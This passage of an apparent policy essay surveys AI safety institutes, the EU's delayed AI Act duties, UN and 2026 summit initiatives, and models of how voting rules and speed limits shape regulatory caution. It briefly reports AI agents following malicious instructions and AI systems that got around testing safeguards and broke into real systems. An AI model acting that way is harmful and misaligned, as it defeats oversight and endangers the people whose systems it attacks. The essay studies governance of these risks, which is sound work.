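The institute's main weakness is that it depends on the companies' goodwill. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. In 2026, however, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the report is right, a company could stop the institute from studying the most important models without breaking any law. In a letter published by UK Parliament, ministers were asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after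 an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter also raised concern that Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role. Such career moves are a risk according to theories of capture, though this one doesn't prove that anyone steered the institute.

### The American institute and the network

The US announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no power to regulate AI. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first budget. In its founding strategy of May 2024, the institute argued that people would benefit from AI only if it was safe, and that safety depended on better science. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

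In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the voluntary agreements with AI developers and the tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and his list of them did not include loss of control over AI. He also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

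These changes went further than the British ones. A planner who feared very large losses would attend to dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate, because proof of the worst ones might come too late. The duty to defend American companies against foreign rules also resembles the IAEA's promotional mandate, except that it serves one country's industry.

The centre still did useful technical work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American models they tested. This was a real weakness that an inspector with no national loyalty would have wanted to know about. But the evaluation also served the government's aim of persuading customers to buy American.

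The two institutes had helped to found an international network in November 2024 with counterparts from Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and elsewhere. Members practised testing the same models together to see whether their methods gave the same answers. In December 2025 the network also dropped "Safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. It has survived, but as a forum for comparing methods, which the new name describes accurately.

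Britain has also looked for partners outside the two leading AI powers. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that other governments became interested after the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed it could exploit security weaknesses. The institute planned to share its best practice with them in July. It gained influence by showing people a danger, much as the American drug regulator did after thalidomide.

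### Why the EU postponed some of its rules

AI bodies generally lack binding powers, but the EU is the main exception. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers "high-risk" systems that companies and governments use in areas such as hiring, lending and policing. The makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

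An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, just before the first original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, said that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply before they knew what the rules required. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses.

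Critics saw a concession to industry. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause, and 127 civil society organisations called the wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is suggestive but incomplete evidence of capture. The industry asked for the change and got much of it, but the standards really were late.

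The delay counts against the claim that an authority can keep to the pace it chooses. The EU had learned something new about its own readiness, but nothing to suggest the systems were less dangerous.

We can learn much less from the Omnibus about catastrophic risk, because it left in place the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025 these developers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

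The same amendment made one rule stricter by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people. Legislators added the ban after a scandal at the start of the year, when users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, made sexualised images of women and children.

### The United Nations and the Bridgetown summit

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy, and its work excludes military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the US, voted against.

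The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel released its preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. These harms are serious, but they are already happening, and an authority that concentrated on them could still miss an unprecedented danger.

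Representatives of 170 countries took part in the dialogue. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the sessions on safe AI with Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Bogantes Zamora found that the scientists and the diplomats had no structured way to talk to one another. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) want a formal channel before the next round in May 2027. Without one, the diplomats could keep to their existing agenda even after the panel warned of a new danger.

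On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where António Guterres, the secretary-general, called on governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to press for it.

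Three days earlier, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had ruled out an authority, although independent oversight sounds like the start of one. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes him as saying "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

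The summit's Call to Action also urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which would profit from wider use of AI, said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but also needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries.

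This demand differs from the IAEA's promotional mandate because no single body has a legal duty both to spread AI and to restrain it, and because part of the money would pay for safety work. Gill pointed out that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country that can test a model in its own language can find failures the developer missed.

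The political bargain is similar, though. Governments that fear being left behind may support oversight only if they also get access. Providing chips would also make the inspectors' work harder. By the MIRI draft's figures, a regional pool of 1,000 H100 chips could reach the draft's upper limit for a training run, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about eleven days. A cautious authority could still provide such pools, but it would need to monitor them from the start.

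### More cautious words in late 2026

Political leaders became much more willing to talk about loss of control in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland, along with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and asked for mandatory tests before release and shared reports of serious incidents. By 20 November, 32 countries and the Commission had signed. The US, China and the UK were not among the first signatories.

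The call comes closer to an international authority than any of the summit declarations. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". If a threshold were crossed, the institution could only call a meeting, not stop a training run. The leaders committed only to exploring the idea.

| Initiative in 2026 | What it offers | Binding power |
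|---|---|---|
| Norwegian and Finnish call, September | Standards, incident reports and a possible new institution | None |
| US–China dialogue, September | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | None announced |
| Paris Call for AI Security, November | Pledges to test dangerous capabilities and share warnings | None |
| Bridgetown, November | Talks on a framework | None |
| Manchester Compact, November | Four principles to negotiate in 2027 | None yet |

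Both governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes the pledges they made on 9 November. In a video message to Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to access markets. This condition would give the pledges some force because few AI companies would want to lose the European market, just as the threatened trade ban gave force to tuna quotas.

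The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four principles: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public good. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to these principles.

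The prime minister based his argument for safety mainly on a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that no known method can ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Although the institute had dropped "Safety" from its name, in this case it provided the early warning its founders had wanted.

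It is less clear what the government will do with the warning. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that it also decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can hold up the Compact, and British companies would face no new AI law in the meantime. Four days after Burnham's speech, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026) summarised a Politico account of the obstacles, which include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

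The US–China dialogue matters most, because both the MIRI draft and Plan A depend on those two governments. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, and Washington also announced a channel for AI incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

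An incident channel could help even without a treaty, since it might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But such talks can easily lapse. American and Chinese officials held an earlier dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It produced no published agreement, and the American government changed eight months later.

### Did priorities follow risk, politics or incidents?

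Official attention to severe risk rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and rose again in late 2026. AI capabilities and the evidence of danger grew throughout, so risk alone can't explain the fall. The American election and the desire of British and European governments for faster economic growth explain much of it.

Politics explains the later rise less well. Trump was still president when his government agreed to the dialogue with China, and Britain still had a Labour government, though under a new prime minister. Incidents explain it better. The Norwegian and Finnish call cites them, and Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry that he believed AI had enabled. But several heads of AI companies had publicly asked for a slower pace in the week before the call, so leaders may also have been responding to expert warnings.

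The best evidence of foresight is that governments founded the institutes in 2023, before any serious accident. Like the Arctic fishing agreement, the institutes were also cheap, since governments paid for some researchers and computers and gave up no growth.

These bodies' work changed less than their names and speeches, which suggested a sharp turn away from caution in 2025 and another towards it in 2026. The British institute studied loss of control under both its names, and the American one kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons. Technical staff seem to have focused on severe risks more steadily than the ministers above them, at least where ministers left those risks within the staff's remit.

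Three changes of direction in three years are too few to choose between explanations with any confidence. An irrelevant explanation with an even chance of matching each change would still match all three one time in eight. Most of these bodies also can't restrict anything, so they have never had to decide whether to block a profitable system that carries a small chance of disaster, a decision that would show whether they are patient or risk-averse.

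The European Commission could be the first to face that choice. It can now order a company to withdraw a powerful model. The company would probably be American, and the US government has objected to European technology rules before.

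## Which rules would make an authority more cautious, and at what cost?

An authority's voting rule can make the same members look timid or reckless. Suppose nine governments vote on whether to allow the next step in AI development, and each is independently 70% likely to favour it. If all nine must agree, the step goes ahead only 4% of the time, because 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. Under a simple majority, it goes ahead about 90% of the time. If it goes ahead unless all nine object, they stop it about once in 50,000 votes.

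Nine such members disagree in 96% of votes, so the outcome depends mostly on the default rule, which determines what happens when they disagree. The step doesn't happen if taking it requires unanimity, as in the MIRI draft, but it goes ahead if stopping it requires unanimity.

### When members think alike

Real governments wouldn't decide independently, since they would read the same reports and follow the same allies. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The World Forager Elite* (2020) that regulators around the world tend to copy one another, because people blame them far more for a failure if they departed from what others were doing. His examples include human cloning, which some people had expected China to allow, and the sudden worldwide adoption of lockdowns in early 2020.

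The table shows how often the step goes ahead if members sometimes or always share a view. In the middle column, all nine share a view half the time and decide independently the rest of the time.

| Rule | Independent views | Shared view half of the time | Always a shared view |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must agree | 4% | 37% | 70% |
| Seven must agree | 46% | 58% | 70% |
| Five must agree | 90% | 80% | 70% |
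| Goes ahead unless all nine object | Almost 100% | 85% | 70% |

A veto rule matters less the more the authority's members think alike. For example, if nine governments each hold a veto but all rely on the same mistaken briefing, their vetoes offer little protection.

A strict rule also isn't necessarily good. Suppose one step in ten is dangerous, and each member favours safe steps 75% of the time and dangerous ones 25% of the time. Each member then favours 70% of all steps, as before.

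| Votes needed to proceed | Safe steps approved | Dangerous steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8% | 0.0004% |
| 8 | 30% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 92% |

If the council requires eight votes instead of all nine, it approves nearly four times as many safe steps and still very rarely approves dangerous ones. A planner who considered a disaster 10,000 times as bad as losing a safe step would choose the eight-vote rule. Unanimity becomes the best rule only if the disaster is about 20,000 times as bad, and many people would say human extinction is that bad.

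These figures are for a single vote, but a company can apply again. If members formed their views afresh each year, a dangerous step proposed every year would have a 63% chance of winning a simple majority within twenty years. If approval required eight votes, the chance would be about 0.2%. Real members would change their minds less often, but an approval is usually harder to reverse than a refusal, so repeated votes favour those who want to go ahead.

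Deadlines can also determine whether a model is released by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require the American testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate powerful models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. CAISI's capacity would therefore limit the requirement's effect. If companies released 20 models a year and CAISI could evaluate 12 in time, the other eight would be released without a completed evaluation. A government could weaken the rule by cutting CAISI's staff, without changing the rule itself. If companies instead had to wait for the evaluation to finish, staff cuts would delay their releases and give them a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI.

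### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A fixed limit ignores what people learn later, but a council that can change its limit at any time may do so for bad reasons. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that avoids both problems. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can't undo the scaling. Both scaling up and waiting reveal more about the technology, but scaling up is risky and waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

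The best rule in the model is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in control, given what it knows. It sets the cap at that level and revises it as evidence arrives. The company may choose to stay below the cap.

To see why this works, suppose society gains 1 from the next step if the technology is beneficial and loses 20 if it is harmful. The company receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss. Society benefits on average if the chance of harm is below 1/21, or about 5%, while the company benefits if it is below 1/6, or about 17%. If the regulator puts the chance at 10%, the cap prevents a step the company would have taken, but at 3% the cap allows it. Even when the cap allows the step, a company that has privately found a 30% chance of harm will hold back. Because the company accepts more risk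 than society would, whenever it holds back, society would also want it to if it had the same information.

This is also why the cap gives the best worst-case guarantee. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than direct control by the regulator, and the cap matches it. In every other case, the cap does at least as well as direct control. "Worst case" here refers to what the company knows and wants, so the regulator can still allow a step that turns out to be disastrous.

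Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would keep without being forced to. Any other rule with the same guarantee uses the same cap but adds taxes or payments below it. The regulator would later do better by changing those taxes or payments, and a company that expected this might stall to get better terms. Under the cap alone, the regulator always does what it would choose to do on the current evidence.

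The proof assumes that the regulator has society's preferences, which is a large part of the planner assumption. In the earlier example of harm that appears late, an official would accept up to a 29% chance of harm, while the company's own limit is 17%, so the official's cap would never restrict the company. The model also assumes that the regulator has a single constant discount rate. Two governments with different rates could raise the cap every few years without learning anything new. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

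The tuna commission uses a formula to calculate quotas from survey data, so its limits adjust to evidence. An AI authority would need comparably informative data before it could set limits this way.

### Can an authority limit both danger and delay?

An authority may want to promise both that AI will never be too dangerous in any one month and that its limits won't delay development so long that a rival catches up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the authority can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

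As in Gan's model of three racing laboratories, going from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The authority caps the three companies' combined hazard rate at about 4.9% a month. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so development can last at most 30 months.

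Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With every chip working on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 months. That fits within 30 months, but if safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take at least 34 months. The promises are incompatible under any rule if productivity is below 57% of the assumed level (17.2/30).

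This minimum leaves no chips for developing AI, so a workable plan needs higher productivity. In Gan's plan, companies spend the first year only on safety, then do the development they would have done at full speed. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development takes an eighth of their chips instead of half, leaving the rest for safety work. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, it is unclear whether any plan would work.

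At exactly 69%, which Gan calls the plan's productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the services' value over five years. If the authority could be sure that productivity was at the assumed level, it could choose a plan under which customers would lose only 4.1% and the risk would still be about 8%. Measuring how well safety work reduces danger could therefore be very valuable to an authority, even if the research itself didn't make AI safer.

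These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the 18 months and the 75% as examples, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Gan points out that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5–10%. If the risk and the ceiling were lower by the same proportion, the 57% and 69% would stay the same.

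Even an 8% risk would be too high for many of the planners discussed earlier. When AI only raised incomes, Jones's planner with γ = 2 accepted a risk of at most 4.9%. The ceiling alone would guarantee much less safety, since a 4.9% monthly risk compounds to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

### Rules that slow AI without making it safer

An authority could instead limit the share of chips that companies use to make AI more capable. The pace would then be predictable, but the danger would depend on how well safety research worked. In Gan's scenario, a limit that delays completion by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because people live with each dangerous system for longer. With a ceiling on danger, the length of the delay would depend on safety research. If that research were half as productive as assumed, the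 ceiling would delay development by 25 months, and if it were a quarter as productive, by 52 months. Few governments with a rival a year behind would accept either delay.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project thinks that most of the extra time should come late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, a year-long pause at the very start works best and cuts the risk to 15%, because early safety research protects against everything that follows and a late pause leaves people living with a system that is already dangerous. A later pause becomes clearly better only if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, in which case it is best to start after about nine months. The best time to pause therefore depends partly on how much today's safety methods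 will help with much stronger systems, which nobody knows.

### Other ways to protect caution

An authority could put promotion and safety in separate bodies, as Congress did when it split the US Atomic Energy Commission, so that no one would have to judge a technology they were also supposed to promote. This separation is likely to fail because the same governments would control both bodies and could tell the safety officials to care more about growth. The safety body might also become too strict, because it would get no credit for useful AI.

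Assessed funding means members pay fees set by a formula and can't choose which work their money supports. This would protect research on dangers that interest no particular donor, and it would remove the incentive to approve more training runs for the licence fees. But members can still pay late, freeze the fees or leave. The risk is greatest if one country pays a large share, so it would help to limit each member's share and collect fees several years in advance.

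Officials who serve a long single term don't have to seek reappointment, and more of the harm from a bad approval appears while they are still in office. In the example of late harm, if half of the harm appeared during the term instead of a quarter, the highest chance of harm the official would accept would fall from 29% to 17%. But a bad appointment also lasts longer. Members could try to choose officials more cautious than themselves, like Rogoff's banker, but governments that want growth have little reason to appoint them.

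Limits on moves to industry would make officials less inclined to please a future employer, but would also deter the people the authority most needs. Suppose an engineer could earn $800,000 a year more at an AI company. A two-year ban on such jobs after leaving the authority would cost that engineer $1.6 million, so many engineers would never join. The authority could keep paying former staff during the ban, which would be expensive but probably worth it for the few who approve the largest training runs.

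The most ambitious of these rules would rely on outside risk assessors. In the AI Futures Project's version, several independent groups get the same access to a company as its employees do. Each group estimates the risk the company will create over a coming period, and the government sets a maximum for the weighted average of their estimates, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could meet the limit without slowing down, by withdrawing a system that had misbehaved or by using a safer but more expensive design. Neither step would count towards meeting a limit on computation.

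Companies would probably press the assessors for low estimates, and bias would be hard to prove. Even if the true risk were 1% a month, a year would pass without a catastrophe 89% of the time, so an assessor who had put the monthly risk at 0.01% would usually look right. The AI Futures Project accepts that a compute limit is harder to corrupt, because anyone can see that it applies equally to every company. It also notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which is far lower than 1% a month.

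The authority's caution would also depend on how it combined the estimates. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 6%, the average of 2.2% breaks a 1% limit, but the median of 0.5% meets it. The median would stay at 0.5% however high the most worried assessor's estimate was.

Expiry dates are supposed to stop rules from outliving their purpose. Resources' *The Regulatory Limiting Condition* observes that rules gain supporters, and that governments usually weigh a rule's costs and benefits when they introduce it but not after seeing its effects. An expiry date would force an AI authority to reassess its rules. But if its council couldn't agree, a limit would then lapse instead of staying in force. In the example of nine members with independent views, a majority would vote to renew the limit only about 10% of the time.

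The end of an agreement could be particularly dangerous if computing power had accumulated unused. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could then advance very quickly. A safer rule would replace an expiring limit with a slightly higher one, chosen in advance, so that a deadlock led to slow growth instead of a permanent freeze or a sudden release.

### What strict rules cost

Rules that make an authority more cautious restrict wise councils as well as careless ones. In the example of a nine-member council where one step in ten is dangerous, requiring unanimity blocks 92% of the safe steps. Some of the blocked steps might have led to medicines that saved many lives.

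A binding rule protects against a council that would decide badly. Suppose the rule gives up 1 unit of benefit if the council would have decided well, and prevents a loss of 10 units if it would have decided badly. The rule is then worth having if the chance of a bad council is above 1/11, or about 9%. The record of fishing commissions suggests the chance is higher. But governments careless enough to need such a rule might never agree to it.

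People who expect large benefits from AI think delay would do much more harm. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his analysis, giving extra weight to the worst-off people favors an earlier launch, presumably because the old and sick have the least time to wait. *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique* compares a halt to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. These arguments are strongest against a total halt and weaker against a rule that restricts only the next generation of AI and leaves existing AI in use.

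Strict rules could also address the wrong problem. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies, whose harms included inequality. It recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. This costs little, and many of the same inspectors and tests would be useful under a treaty. But somebody still has to decide when regulation is necessary, and most of the fishing and nuclear bodies tightened their rules only after serious damage.

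### Would global regulation lead to stagnation?

In *Why Excess Regulation* (2026), Robin Hanson argues that regulation tends to hold progress back even when nobody intends it to. Companies compete and quickly find and adopt better ways of doing things, while governments adapt slowly. Yet governments have great influence over companies and often treat companies' influence over them as corruption, so the slower system steers the faster one. Hanson also argues that all countries copy each other's rules, which would leave none with different rules to show what the others are missing.

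*This Time Is Always Different* applies this to an AI pause. Hanson says that committees with the power to hold back a change until it seemed good have typically blocked it indefinitely, and he knows of none that eventually allowed it.

The evidence in earlier sections is more mixed. Whaling supports Hanson's theory, because the whaling commission has never used its cautious method of calculating safe catches to allow commercial hunting. But the tuna commission began raising its quotas within a few years of its deepest cut, and American officials relaxed their approach to drug approval when critics named the medicines that patients were missing. Countries also differ more on nuclear power than the theory predicts. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China was building many new ones.

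The whaling ban lasted partly because few of the commission's members had anything to gain from ending it. Many governments and companies would gain a great deal from ending an AI pause, so I expect the greater danger is that it ends too early. A pause is more likely to become permanent if it stays effective long enough for the AI companies to disappear, because they would be the main lobby for lifting it.

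Supporters of a halt reply that they want it to end once the world agrees either that advanced AI is safe or that the remaining risk is worth taking. They can also argue that a later generation could end a pause that had lasted too long, but nobody could reverse extinction. These arguments are strong for a pause of a few decades. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction that only better technology could reduce, a twenty-year pause lowers the chance of survival by about 2 percentage points. A planner who cared only about survival would accept the pause if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. A pause of several centuries would be much harder to justify.

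### Could the authority become too powerful?

Hanson also writes that the powers a committee would need to enforce a global pause "seem scary huge". *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his earlier argument that delaying all irreversible change for a century or more would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war or pandemics. An authority that dealt only with the largest AI training runs would be closer to the less intrusive case, at least at first.

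An authority could need more power over time. If algorithms kept improving at the rate cited in the MIRI draft, an ability that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which 16 advanced chips could perform in about three days. Inspectors might start by visiting a few hundred data centres and later have to search offices. The draft's ban on research into better algorithms could prevent this, but it is intrusive in another way.

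According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded Evitable to stop the race to superintelligence, thinks the most robust approach would be to stop making advanced AI chips. The article argues that such proposals become more troubling once one asks how they would be enforced. Closing a few factories would require much less surveillance than watching every computer, but it would leave existing chips in use and harm harmless uses too.

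Other critics worry about world government in general. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that it would leave people with no other country to move to and end useful competition between governments, and that at worst it could become a tyranny nobody could escape. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that even if some future discovery would destroy civilisation unless the world changed how it governs itself, giving a global government the power to prevent this would probably raise the total risk of existential catastrophe.

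The danger would remain even if the authority were competent. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that a capable world government with the wrong goals could keep its citizens content and prevent rivals from arising while civilisation slowly declined, whereas an incompetent one would at least probably collapse.

An authority that could only limit training runs would be much less powerful than any of these governments. It would have no army and would depend on its members to enforce its decisions. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses American nuclear power to argue that even severe regulation can leave the rest of society largely unchanged. No reactor ordered in the US after 1978 started operating until 2023, but the country did not become a police state. The example is a better reason not to fear tyranny than not to fear stagnation, since it also shows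 that a useful technology can stall for decades.

The concern about power is most serious for an authority that builds advanced AI itself. A joint project with the world's only superintelligence might not need its members' armies to enforce its decisions, and its members might be unable to stop it. But refusing to create an authority wouldn't necessarily keep power dispersed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) expects a company, country or coalition to build AGI at some point, and any of them might then gain a similar advantage. Supporters of a halt can therefore claim that it prevents a dangerous concentration of power, if the body enforcing it doesn't build AI.

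An authority's mistakes might also be hard to correct. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines people stuck with rules that suit their work badly, one of whom complains that governments "aren't exactly corrigible". It also warns that very heavy rules can disempower the regulator. For example, a state with a good outside option might leave an authority that had become too strict.

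Members could protect themselves from an unjust authority by limiting its powers to chips and large training runs, letting a court overrule it, and keeping the right to leave. But each protection also makes caution easier to undo. For example, a government that can leave with a year's notice could do so even when the authority is acting wisely.
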